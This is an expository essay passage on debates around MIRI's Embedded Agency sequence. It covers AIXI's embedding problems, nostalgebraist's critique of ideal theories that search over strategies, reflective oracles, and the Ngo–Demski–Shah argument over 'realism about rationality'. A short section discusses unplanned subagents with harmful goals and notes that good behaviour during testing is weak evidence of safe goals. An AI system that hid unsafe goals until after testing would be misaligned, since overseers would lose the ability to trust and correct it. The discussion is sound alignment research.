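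Shah called the missing grain of truth one of the problems that confused him most. For decision theory, he could name rough methods that did not obviously fail as systems became more capable, such as learning causal models or learning from experience which ways of making decisions tend to work. He found it much less clear what an agent should do when the truth was not among its hypotheses. A Bayesian whose evidence counts against every hypothesis ends up trusting the one it has disproved least, and a purely logical reasoner gets an error. Shah then softened this slightly, because systems that learn a model of their environment from experience also did not obviously fail as they scaled.

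The next issue of his newsletter included an example of what can go wrong. A system that infers people's goals from their behaviour concludes that a student who studies all the time likes studying. This may predict the student's behaviour with 99 per cent accuracy, but the student wants good grades. The system gets the goal wrong because it cannot represent long-term plans. Such errors matter most when another system then acts on the inferred goal.

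On the rest of the world-models post, Shah only compared the problem of using several levels of description to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to plan at more than one level of detail. He noted that Demski and Garrabrant were more interested in conflicts between the levels than in how an agent would learn them.

### Whether a part can contain the whole

The sequence attributes Emmy's difficulty partly to the fact that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". A commenter replied that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can in principle represent a larger whole. Someone answered that this only works for infinite sets. A computer's memory is finite. An agent with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, and a world made up of that memory and one independent bit can be in twice as many, so the agent's states cannot match the world's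 one for one.

Another commenter then asked about quines, programs that print their own source code. These are a better counterexample because they are finite yet contain a complete description of themselves. A commenter on a later post about a different subject developed the point, arguing that two programs can behave identically but differ enormously in length, so an agent could hold an exact but compact description of a world that contains it. This makes it unclear in what sense the agent is smaller than the world.

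Later in the same chapter, Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions and still be able to work out only a tiny part of what follows from them. The argument from size is therefore much stronger as a claim about computation than as a claim about storage. The slogan about the agent's head is misleading, but the problem of reasoning with limited computation remains.

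A shorter comment under the full text raises a more serious objection to the structure of the sequence. It points out that ontological crises, in which an agent's best theory turns out not to include the things it cares about, could happen to a dualistic agent too. This seems right. If Alexei cared about the castles in his game and then learned that the game's code contained only coloured dots, he would have to decide what counted as a castle, even though he is outside the game. AIXI avoids this problem only because its goal is a reward signal rather than something in its model of the world.

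The best defence is that embedded agents find the problem harder to avoid. They are too small to work at the level of atoms, so they have to rely on rough concepts like "chair", and Demski and Garrabrant think everything humans value exists only at that level. This explains why the problem is worse for embedded agents, but being embedded does not cause it. The objection therefore counts against the claim that all the listed problems come from one source. The announcement of the 2020 revision lists no change that addresses this objection.

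### Subagents with limited goals

Shah objected that the post on subsystem alignment seemed to assume subagents would have long-term goals. He gave the example of writing his own newsletter, which he treated as a subgoal, rarely thinking about how it served his wider aims. But he did not recheck every word until the email went out, as someone who wanted the best possible newsletter at any cost would. A subagent could likewise have limited time, a restricted set of actions, or instructions to use only normal methods.

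This is a good reply to the example of a subagent that cares only about stairs, but Demski and Garrabrant think a careful designer could perhaps avoid that mistake anyway. Shah strongly agreed with their main worry, which is about subagents that nobody planned. He thought such subagents were quite likely to appear, though not guaranteed, and that they could cause a catastrophe if nobody checked them.

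In 2020 Demski and Garrabrant added a section to *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* on whether limits could help in these cases. Their example is the very simple task of finding a program that only ever prints ones. Printing a single zero is a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code, so the only test is to run the program and watch. Some programs print ones for a very long time before printing a zero. The longest such wait among programs of a given length grows faster with that length than any computable function, so no practical amount of watching can rule out a late zero in the worst case. Allowing only short programs gives some reassurance, but it fades very quickly as the length limit rises. The difficulty remains if only fast programs are allowed, because slightly more code is enough to extend the wait.

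This worst-case argument concerns limits on a program's length and speed, while Shah had proposed limits on a subagent's goals. If a search could reliably produce programs with modest goals, much of the danger would go away. But someone would have to confirm that the goals were modest, and the new section explains why good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of that.

Shah raised no specific objection on robust delegation. He said it was the subproblem closest to his own work on getting AI systems to do what a person wants, and that he had many thoughts about it that would take a while to untangle.

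### Whether AIXI really fails

The last group of objections was in defence of AIXI. One commenter thought the sequence overcomplicated a simple matter, since Hutter had already proposed computable versions of AIXI. The best known of these considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The commenter argued that this version applies to every arrangement of agent and environment, including one inside the other, and that it simply becomes AIXI when the limits go to infinity.

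Demski and Garrabrant answer a similar complaint by imagining an argument between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer objects that nobody could ever run the theorist's model, and the theorist replies that its purpose is to help people understand something. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, so they don't fault AIXI for being impractical. They think it explains how an agent could do well by updating over a good enough list of hypotheses, and that embedded agents also face problems of a different kind. For example, a computable version of AIXI that tests every program with a running time below some limit must itself run for much longer than that limit, so it is still missing from its own list of hypotheses. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist took a related doubt much further and argued that no ideal theory of this type could guide an embedded agent.

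An agent that is missing from its own hypotheses might still behave well. A popular illustration of AIXI's dualism is that it would eventually drop an anvil on its own head, because it cannot represent itself as running on a computer in the world. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, reports that Hutter has always denied this, arguing that people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine.

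Wyeth proposed a version of AIXI that might avoid the anvil. It recalculates what it would have done at each past step and can compare this with what it sees itself doing. If engineers first tamper harmlessly with its hardware, it can learn that physical interference changes its actions, and then infer that an anvil would change them permanently. Wyeth proved that this version copes with such interference as well as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of its environment. The argument that it would therefore avoid anvils is informal, and assumes that someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI.

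In their 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter look for a formal proof that AIXI fails when embedded. Their test agent, which they call joint AIXI, predicts its own actions and observations together, so its behaviour becomes evidence about what kind of world it is in. But none of the programs it considers can generate its actual choices, so Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

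The first proof shows a failure in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's prediction method learns this rule whatever actions the agent takes. For some sequences of actions, however, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero.

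Wyeth and Hutter's second result is more encouraging. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. If it rescales them to add up to one, it eventually assigns the correct observation a probability close to one in any computable, deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

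The paper proves that the most direct way of embedding AIXI loses a guarantee that the original has, and that a small correction recovers part of it. It does not prove that AIXI fails when embedded. Both results are about prediction, and an agent can predict well and still choose badly. The failure also depends on sequences of actions that joint AIXI might never choose, so nobody knows whether the agent would learn to behave well in a reasonable environment.

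Wyeth and Hutter think that reflective AIXI, the version with a special oracle, neatly resolves the problems they studied. They add that a computer can approximate one of these oracles more and more closely the longer it runs, a practical advantage they think people may have underappreciated. This gives reflective AIXI a better claim to being computable than anyone has shown for the original AIXI.

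## The argument that ideal theories cannot guide embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI is the wrong theory for an agent like Emmy, but they treat it as an inspiration. They would like to understand Emmy as well as they understand Alexei. In November 2018 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that nobody can reasonably want a theory like AIXI for embedded agents.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) covers how an agent can represent a world too large to fit inside its head. One passage discusses a definition of intelligence by Laurent Orseau, in which a super-intelligent designer looks at reality from outside and picks an agent to place in it. Embedded agents cannot step outside the universe to think about how to think, so the post calls for a "theory of rational belief for situated agents" with foundations about as strong as those Bayesian reasoning gives to dualistic agents. Two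 days after the post appeared, nostalgebraist replied to this passage that theories of this type get nearly all their content from the outside view. He turned the comment into a separate post on 4 November, "When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?"

### Strategies, and the rule that searches them

A strategy is a complete procedure for predicting or acting. One rule an agent could follow is to find the best of all the strategies it could actually run, judging by its observations so far, and use that one. Theorists usually soften this rule to an average over all those strategies that gives more weight to the ones with a better record. Either version does about as well as the best of these strategies, because it has access to all of them.

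Usually, though, *R* is not in *S*, because the agent can't search through everything it could run. Theorists accept this because they are describing ideal behaviour and don't expect anyone to implement it.

The problem, for nostalgebraist, is that anything a person builds and runs is a single member of *S*. Suppose the builder has learned that it helps to average over several models and to prefer simple ones, and writes a program that does both internally. *R* compares whole programs with each other, so it adds only the further benefit of searching all of *S*, which no agent that anyone can build will have.

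He concluded that it is misleading to call good practical agents approximations to the ideal. A strong chess player's moves will resemble those of someone who consults all possible chess players and weights their advice by past results, even though the strong player consults nobody.

In Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, *S* contains every computable predictor, and *R* is their weighted average, which no computer can calculate. One commenter objected that Solomonoff induction only observes and predicts, so it has no strategies to choose between. But MIRI also describes it as dividing trust among "experts", each a predictor, so the description in terms of *S* and *R* fits well enough.

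Logical induction, which MIRI researchers developed to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, is a less extreme example. Its *S* contains betting strategies that run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The algorithm sets its probabilities so that none of these strategies can make unlimited profits from them. The algorithm is computable, but it is slower than any strategy in *S*, so *R* is again outside *S*. A third example, Bayesian reasoning by an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, fitted the pattern less well by nostalgebraist's own account.

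### A weather station with four forecasters

In an invented example of the argument, a weather station must state each evening how likely rain is the next day, and its battery can power only one forecasting program. Of the four available, one always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain, one always gives 80, and one always gives 20. The fourth gives an 80 per cent chance that tomorrow's weather will differ from today's. Five of the next ten days are wet and five are dry, and the weather changes on nine of them.

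*R* starts by giving each forecaster equal weight and then updates by Bayes' rule. A forecaster's loss depends on the probability it gave to the outcomes of all ten days together, and each halving of that probability adds one bit.

| Forecaster | Probability given to the ten days | Loss in bits | Weight in *R* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.00098 | 10.0 | 3.5% |
| Always 80% rain | 0.00010 | 13.2 | 0.4% |
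| Always 20% rain | 0.00010 | 13.2 | 0.4% |
| 80% chance of a change | 0.02684 | 5.2 | 95.8% |
| *R*, the average of all four | 0.00701 | 7.2 | |

*R* loses only 1.9 bits more than the best forecaster, although nobody had to know in advance which forecaster was best. With four equally trusted forecasters, the gap can never exceed two bits, however long the station runs. But computing *R* requires running all four programs every evening, and the battery can power only one.

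Now suppose the station gets a battery four times as large. It can then run the average, but that makes the average a member of *S*, along with every other program the larger battery can power. Searching over all of those would again take more energy than the station has. The same would happen after any upgrade, so the station can never match *R*.

The station's makers could avoid this problem by calculating *R* on a big computer in the office and installing the forecaster that does best. This works whenever a designer has much more computing power than the agent and good data about the agent's world. People deciding how to think have no such designer, and neither would an AI system more capable than its makers.

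### Replies from chess, engineering and mathematics

One commenter replied that an impossible ideal can lead to a practical design, and gave minimax search in chess as an example. Full minimax works through every possible continuation of the game, assuming that each side always picks its best move. It would play perfect chess, but no computer could ever finish the search. Programs that look only a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate who is winning still play quite well. The commenter also suspected that the more general a problem is, the more its solution has to resemble brute-force search.

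In reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that many different procedures reach the same ideal if they run forever. Being a cut-off version of the ideal therefore cannot explain why one of them works well, since they are all cut-off versions of it. He had made this point before with infinite series for π, such as these two:

$$\pi=4\left(1-\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{5}-\cdots\right)\qquad\qquad \pi=\sqrt{12}\left(1-\frac{1}{3\cdot 3}+\frac{1}{5\cdot 3^2}-\cdots\right)$$

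Ten terms of the series on the left give about 3.04, while ten terms of the one on the right give π correctly to five decimal places. The difference comes from the series, not from π. Similarly, a shallow search plays decent chess because of facts about chess, such as how often looking a few moves ahead reveals that a piece is in danger.

He also thought that his argument did not apply to minimax, because minimax searches over moves, while *R* searches over every procedure the agent could use, including every search procedure. This seems right, but it also limits his argument. AIXI's formula contains both a look-ahead over future actions, much like minimax, and an average over all programs. The chess example is a reasonable defence of the look-ahead, and his argument applies only to the average.

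Another commenter, who defended AIXI at length, compared rejecting general theories to wanting airplanes without fluid dynamics, and gave an example from computer vision. Working out exactly how a depth camera is moving through a scene is very hard, but engineers can use a much easier method if they assume that successive images differ mainly by a simple geometric transformation. If the system later misbehaves, that assumption is an obvious possible cause. nostalgebraist answered that he did not object to general theories as such, only to the claim that one specific type of ideal could explain why a given implementation does well or badly. The camera example doesn't refute this, because the ideal there is an exact statement of the problem, not a search over all possible ways of solving it.

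A more technical reply challenged the claim that *R* falls outside *S*. One can compare Solomonoff's average with the enumerable semimeasures, a larger class than the computable predictors. A semimeasure assigns probabilities that may add up to less than one, and it is enumerable if a program can approximate them ever more closely from below, even without a way to compute how close the approximation is. Solomonoff's average belongs to this class and predicts as well as any other member, to within a constant. An ideal of this type can therefore belong to the set it searches.

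The correction is sound but of little use for building an agent, because approaching a probability gradually is not enough to let the agent act on it by a deadline. The commenter agreed that Solomonoff induction still fails as a theory of embedded agency, and wondered whether it might do well only by finding and mimicking some better method, since a published theorem shows that some members of the class predict equally well without being versions of Solomonoff's average. Someone else replied that the theorem proves very little, since adding a fishing hook to a Swiss army knife also produces a different tool that solves all the same problems.

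### The hydration theory, and Bayes' rule on a small scale

Engineers do sometimes search over strategies. A commenter mentioned neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good neural network designs. This is practical because the program tests only a small sample of the possible designs. The commenter was unsure whether people find such methods by starting from an impractical ideal and keeping what they can, or by starting from something that works and adding to it.

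In nostalgebraist's view, practical lore usually comes before theory. People favoured simple explanations long before Solomonoff formalised that preference. He compared the ideals to a "hydration theory" of rationality, which consists of the advice to do the most rational thing and also to drink enough water. Most rational behaviour conforms to this theory, and drinking water is usually a good idea, so the theory can look successful, but its success comes from the advice to be rational. If the serious ideals were like this, they would seem to explain methods that already work and would rarely lead anyone to new ones. He thought machine learning fitted this pattern. Many of its techniques can be interpreted as Bayesian averaging over some set of models, but most of the excitement is about the models, and nobody derived neural networks from Bayesian principles.

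In his newsletter, Rohin Shah broadly agreed with the argument. He did not expect much insight from an ideal that is only a search over feasible strategies. But he thought Bayes' rule was different, because it gives people a quantitative way to handle hypotheses and evidence, and they can use it on a short list of hypotheses. He doubted that assuming logical omniscience added much to the ordinary rule, though he thought the omniscient version would have helped people find the practical one if it had come first.

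The weather station example supports both of them. Suppose the station's battery can power only two forecasters, and it averages the one that expects changes with the one that always gives 50 per cent. Over the same ten days it loses 6.2 bits, slightly less than *R* lost with all four. If it instead averages the two that always give 80 and 20 per cent, it loses 13.2 bits, more than it would have lost with the 50 per cent forecaster alone. Shah is right that a small agent can benefit from using Bayes' rule. But the station used the same rule both times, so the seven-bit difference came entirely from the choice of forecasters, which Bayes' rule does not guide.

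The argument also has an exception, which nostalgebraist's own summary of it allows for. He wrote that a search can have practical implications only if the space it searches is weak enough to leave out something feasible. Predicting a biased coin meets this condition. Let *S* contain only forecasters that give heads the same fixed probability on every toss. If the Bayesian average starts by trusting all of these equally, then after *h* heads in *n* tosses the probability it gives to heads on the next toss is

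$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

After seven heads in ten tosses, the formula gives 8/12, or about 67 per cent. It averages over infinitely many forecasters but is not one of them, because its forecast changes from toss to toss. Anyone can still compute it by keeping two counts. Here the ideal is outside *S*, but it is also a usable method that someone might not have found otherwise.

So the argument works only against ideals that search over everything an agent could run, which includes Solomonoff induction when the agent is a computer. Some useful ideals search over a narrower class. nostalgebraist's original claim that taking embeddedness seriously would make all theories of this general type "irrelevant or useless" was therefore too strong.

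### Reflective oracles

One commenter doubted that the argument had anything to do with embeddedness. The commenter reasoned that an agent like AIXI can be embedded in a world that is itself uncomputable, so perhaps nostalgebraist was only pointing out that AIXI is a poor model of agents with limited resources.

He answered that a more powerful world just moves the problem up a level. Such a world also allows uncomputable strategies, and AIXI doesn't search over those, so it is no longer optimal there. The optimal rule would have to be stronger than AIXI, and that rule would again be outside the set of strategies it searched. He granted that the levels might stop at a point where the ideal agent was as powerful as its world. The commenter replied that researchers had already used reflective oracles to find such a point.

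In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Normally an oracle can only answer questions about machines weaker than the ones that use it, so there is an endless hierarchy in which no machine can get answers about its own type. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle.

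The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because "yes" would make the machine output 0 and "no" would make it output 1. The oracle therefore answers "yes" half the time. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the definition permits either answer in such borderline cases.

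MIRI explains the benefit of reflective oracles with rock-paper-scissors. If each player tries to predict the other by simulating its reasoning, the simulations call each other forever. With a reflective oracle, each player can query the oracle about the other instead. An agent can then treat other agents like any other part of its environment, which standard game theory does not do.

Reflective AIXI, which can consult such an oracle, can operate among other agents as powerful as itself. The commenter cited work showing that such agents converge on a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. These agents can run their best strategy, so *R* is in *S* and there is no need to go up another level.

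nostalgebraist thanked the commenter and conceded the point. He had glanced at the papers and filed them under game theory, and now saw that they were very relevant to his concern. They show that a theory of ideal rationality can apply to agents inside the world it describes. The commenter, for his or her part, agreed that the result had little relevance to our world, where nobody has an oracle. In the commenter's view this was a matter of resources and had nothing to do with being embedded.

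### Two meanings of "embedded"

By this stage the two were using "embedded" in different senses. The commenter meant that an agent is located in the world, where other agents can reason about it and it has to reason about itself, while nostalgebraist meant that an agent has limited memory and computing time. He based this on the sequence's statements that "embedded agents need resource-limited, logically uncertain updates" and that "embedded agents are non-Bayesian". Neither statement is true of reflective AIXI, a Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power that is located in a world with other equally powerful agents. He said he would like Demski and Garrabrant to clarify this.

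The sequence's definition covers both meanings, since the opening chapter of *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* describes Emmy as both smaller than her environment and made of the same kind of parts. The two descriptions are consistent, but combining them causes confusion when someone proposes a solution. Reflective AIXI solves much of the problem of location and none of the problem of resources, so whether it counts as a theory of embedded agency depends on which problem the reader has in mind.

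Demski and Garrabrant did not address the argument about *S* and *R* in the sequence itself. On 10 November, six days after the objection was published as a post, the illustrated version of *Embedded World-Models* gained 15 slides on self-reference and the grain of truth. The new slides presented reflective oracles as a real advance that still assumes logical omniscience. They answer part of the request for clarification, whether or not the request prompted them. But MIRI's text still contains both sentences that nostalgebraist considered false of reflective AIXI.

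The theorist in an imagined argument with a programmer defends models that nobody could run, but this does not settle the matter. nostalgebraist objected more specifically that a search over all runnable programs explains nothing about the merits of any particular one.

In ordinary worlds, the two meanings may be harder to separate than reflective AIXI suggests. In *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski et al. represent an agent as an automaton embedded in its environment and conclude that such an agent is always constrained. In their setting, limited resources follow from being located in the world. Reflective AIXI avoids this only because its whole world has access to an oracle. For agents that people might build, nostalgebraist's reading is therefore more important, and the success of reflective oracles does little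 to answer him.

### Embedded self-justification

A year later, on 3 November 2019, nostalgebraist returned to the subject in a post called "embedded self-justification". It begins with a parable about an agent that spends much of its time on a slow calculation it needs for its decisions. The agent puts some effort into improving the method and almost at once finds a far faster one. It then sets up a procedure for deciding when to look for such improvements, finds that this procedure can be improved too, and sets up another procedure above it. Several levels later the agent has hardly moved for a long time, and a "dumb and fast predator" eats it. At each stage nostalgebraist asks whether the agent could have known beforehand how much effort to spend.

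The post divides an agent's methods into an interior and a boundary. The interior contains the methods the agent has tested against alternatives, and the boundary contains the untested methods it used to test them. A company might review its projects, and also review how well its reviews work, but it has to stop at some level, and that untested level then governs everything below it. Any agent that tries to justify how it spent the last second will eventually have to appeal to something on its boundary, which it has examined less than anything else it relies on.

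The 2018 argument was that an agent cannot run the ideal. The 2019 post adds that the agent must also judge its own methods, using the same limited resources it needs for acting. A commenter estimated that if a procedure at each level has to compare *x* procedures from the level below, *N* levels take about *x* to the power of *N* trials. With ten options per level, three levels take a thousand trials and six take a million. The commenter said that people who tune machine-learning systems do stop after a level or two because they expect diminishing returns, an expectation the commenter considered reasonable but impossible to prove. Someone else objected that an agent could search for a proof that a faster method was better, and switch once it found one. That is true, but the agent still has to decide how long to search.

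Another reply drew on MIRI's research and distinguished floors from ceilings. Floors are an agent's foundations, such as its logical axioms, and changing them is hard and risky. Ceilings are the quick judgements an agent makes without considering how to make them. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, these are the networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions, and they are easy to improve a little at a time. The commenter saw logical induction as a kind of highest possible ceiling, which needs no further level above it because nothing can keep better track of which heuristics work. But it is so slow that the commenter compared it to the agent that gets eaten.

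nostalgebraist found the distinction helpful and used it to state what kind of theory he wanted. It would explain what makes quick judgements good, and it would have to be quick enough to apply to them. Otherwise every fast decision would need a slow check afterwards, and the checks would pile up faster than the agent could do them. For a theory of this sort, he wrote, a version that worked but was impractically slow would be a contradiction in terms. Demski and Garrabrant's theorist would disagree.

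He also thought his conclusion threatened the Embedded Agency programme. If agents can only manage their own reasoning as best they can, he argued, then people have no theoretical basis for assessing agents as strong as themselves or stronger. His reason was that if people are powerful enough to assess a proposed AI system in some way, the system they build must be powerful enough to assess itself in that way too. People therefore cannot make an assessment of the AI that it could not make of itself.

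This last step is the weakest part of the case. A theory that is too slow for an embedded agent to use when deciding what to do may still help people assess the agent, because researchers can spend months examining a decision that a machine made in a second. The machine could also use the theory to check its own past decisions.

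## Whether there is a clean theory of agency to find

nostalgebraist's argument counts against one type of ideal theory and leaves room for others. Richard Ngo had raised a broader doubt in September 2018, a month before the first "Embedded Agency" post. In an essay called "Realism about rationality", he questioned whether intelligence has a simple theory of any type, and he wrote that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to this doubt. Alignment researchers have argued about it ever since, and Ngo himself has changed sides.

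### Momentum and fitness

Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. He modelled the name on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought this was because fitness depends on almost everything about an organism and its surroundings.

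He listed nine ideas that seem natural to someone with this mindset. Three are about agents: that a simple and powerful framework describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, and that advanced AI will very likely be an "agent". Three are about knowledge. The first two are that the theory of computation is the foundation for reasoning about evidence, and that a body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief, even for someone with limited computing power. The third is that Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans. Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly continue to disagree. The last three ideas are about values: that some moral reasoning is simply correct, as in mathematics, that people's values would settle into a definite form if they could reflect under ideal conditions, and that contradictory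 preferences are very bad even when they do no obvious harm.

Ngo did not claim that all of these were false. He also did not count AIXI, which works by brute force, as a simple framework for intelligence, just as he would not call physics a simple description of biology.

A conversation about morality had prompted the essay. Ngo had told a friend that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, so it was fine if some of them conflicted. The friend compared this to feeling that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food. The friend argued that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if someone made him far more intelligent, and Ngo replied that there might be no single correct way to do that.

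He meant the essay to explain his position more than to justify it. He argued that intelligence in humans and animals is very messy, as was the closest imitation available in 2018, the neural network. He granted that humans cope with many problems that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests some general ability. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and this does not make fitness any easier to express formally.

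One reader answered with an analogy to astronomy. If one group of early astronomers insisted that planets move in circles because nature must be simple, and another insisted that nature is too complicated for any such rule, the first group would be wrong about circles, but its successors would eventually explain the planets. Ngo replied that planets are an unusually easy case, and a critic quoted his reply years later under Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025). Ngo argued that when sociologists study what makes people happy, or investors study what makes a startup succeed, the experimenters make progress while the theorists may spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions. He considered the habit of turning to physics when thinking about intelligence a very good example of the mindset he was describing.

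Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who develops theories of learning agents, argued that people should expect simple theories of fundamental things and complicated theories of particular ones. Short equations can describe physics but not the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all the planets, and picking it out takes a lot of information. A human brain is also a particular thing, but she thought intelligence in general was at least as fundamental as physics, since people use it to discover physics. Ngo found this somewhat persuasive but thought it mostly restated the disagreement. He pointed out that people use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, even though mathematics is much more complex than tic-tac-toe.

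He also doubted that such a theory would be much use. Evolutionary theory predicts that species that reproduce sexually adapt faster to new environments, but this doesn't help anyone design a better bird. A general theory of intelligence might likewise predict that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar surroundings, which developers could have guessed. Kosoy replied that car engineers depend on chemistry and thermodynamics, especially to prevent explosions too rare to show up in testing. She added that someone in the 1960s could have dismissed cryptography as too messy for theory.

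Kosoy's examples show that a messy subject can have a useful theory, but they are weaker evidence that intelligence has one, because she chose fields that already had useful theories.

After the sequence's last post, Shah drew on Ngo's essay in his newsletter to question whether there was a "nice, clean formulation" of embedded agents. He would not have been surprised if intelligence turned out to be relatively specific to its environment. The methods that make an agent effective in a stock market, for instance, might have little in common with those that work in a forest. Shah held this view tentatively and still supported MIRI's research.

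### What MIRI's research depends on

A year later, in the 2018 Review, Demski wrote that he had not liked Ngo's essay. He thought that people who saw realism about rationality as their main disagreement with MIRI were probably mistaken. He considered rationality more like fitness than momentum, and suspected that giving up realism altogether would not much change how important he thought MIRI's research was. He argued that biologists consider fitness very important and don't seem to care exactly how real it is. He compared MIRI to someone urging biologists to invent the theory of evolution to explain the similarities between animals, and the critics to people replying that biologists didn't need to know about evolution.

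Shah answered that people at MIRI seemed unusually confident that researchers could learn much more about the rationality of ideal agents, that this knowledge would help people build AI systems they understood better, and that it would arrive in time to affect real systems. Shah agreed that there was more to learn, partly agreed that it would help, and did not think it would arrive in time. The best argument he could construct for MIRI's position was realism about rationality, since a theory as exact as physics might lead directly to better designs. He also suggested that Demski might consider current ways of building AI so doomed that even an unlikely alternative was worth pursuing.

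Demski said this last description fitted him best. He was pessimistic about the timing too, but so pessimistic about doing without the theory that he worked as if there would be time. He thought developers might well build powerful systems more or less blindly, using a lot of computing power and enough tricks, but that nobody could align those systems with high confidence without understanding them better.

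Part of the argument was about whether evolution is really a messy subject. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who had once been an intern at MIRI, pointed out that it has exact mathematics, such as the Price equation:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is a trait such as height, *w* is an individual's number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures how strongly the trait is associated with the number of offspring, and the second measures how far offspring differ from their parents. Suppose half the plants in a self-fertilising population are 10 centimetres tall and leave one seedling each, and the other half are 12 centimetres tall and leave three. If the seedlings grow as tall as their parents, the second term is zero. The covariance is 1 and the average number of seedlings is 2, so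 the average height rises by half a centimetre, from 11 to 11.5.

The equation is exact, but a biologist who uses it still has to count the seedlings, and it doesn't explain why tall plants leave more of them. So the theory is clean even though fitness is complicated. Shah accepted this and explained that he had been comparing rationality with fitness alone. He wrote that a complicated input was not a problem as long as people could estimate it well. This exchange weakens Ngo's comparison, because intelligence could be as hard to calculate as fitness and still have a theory as good as evolution.

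Shah then restated the disagreement in terms of layers of abstraction rather than how "real" rationality is. People build complicated things by stacking one abstraction on another. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python does not think about how the machine stores them, and the engineers who built search engines did not think about individual logic gates. This works only if each layer almost never fails. If each of ten layers independently works 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole stack works 99 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per layer, the stack works only 35 per cent of the time.

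An imprecise theory can still support conclusions about things close to it. For example, anyone who knows about evolution can work out that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. Shah thought it was very hard to build a second level on such a theory. He thought advanced AI was at least two levels above MIRI's work, because the theory would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce the AI. He admitted that his own field also used vague concepts, but these were directly about the systems people were building.

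Shah proposed that the real question was whether any theory of rationality is precise enough to build such hierarchies on. He guessed that none is, and thought Demski would guess the opposite. Demski agreed that this was the crux. He had already argued that safety can rest on a few very likely assumptions, without exact predictions, much as people who secure computers try not to rely on an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system someone actually builds, and that an imprecise theory makes it hard even to state them.

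Filan disagreed with Shah about what imprecise theories can do. He argued that people have built successful governments and companies using rough theories, such as the US founders' theory of liberty and the theories of management taught in business schools. Shah classed these governments and companies as one level above their theories. Filan added that a theory can come with error bars. For example, a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for such failures. Shah said he would be surprised if theories of embedded rationality ever came with error bounds narrow enough to be useful, since deep learning theory had not produced such bounds for the field's main successes.

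*Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, separates two doubts. Ngo doubted that there was a mathematical theory of embedded rationality to discover, while Shah mainly doubted that such a theory would help anyone align a real system. The page also notes that Demski fully expected people would one day be able to build agents from the ground up and understand every part. But he thought a theory for predicting what agents do would have to be much more approximate, because nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn from a complex problem.

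### Perfect rationality as a limit

Ngo found Demski's review helpful and used it to restate his view. He no longer wanted to argue that concepts are unreal if nobody can formalise them. He argued instead that some concepts work well in ordinary cases but stop making sense when extended too far. One animal can be fitter than another, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit animal would be, even if it lived forever or had any number of offspring. Ngo suspected that perfect rationality was like this, and that MIRI was studying intelligence mainly in the limit, where the concept made least sense. He thought researchers should start from how intelligence works in actual cases. In a note added to the essay in 2020, he described the core disagreement as being about how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about by studying the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence.

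Demski agreed in part. He had recently been working on systems that behave like agents in only some respects, and he accepted that agent foundations might have put too much emphasis on the idealised limit. But he objected strongly to Ngo's use of logical induction as an example. He said it was meant to describe a reasoner with limited computing power, and that it treats rationality as a matter of how a reasoner improves, with no final ideal to approach. He added that embedded agency is also largely about constraints like limited computing power. He said MIRI had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to "drag it down to Earth".

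Ngo doubted that this would get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski replied that the starting point had already proved useful, since probability theory began with gambling games and people now use it everywhere. This defends probability theory well, but it is a weaker defence of the ideals that MIRI built on it. Nostalgebraist's argument about ideals that involve searching every strategy an agent could run applies to several of them.

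### "We are confused about agency"

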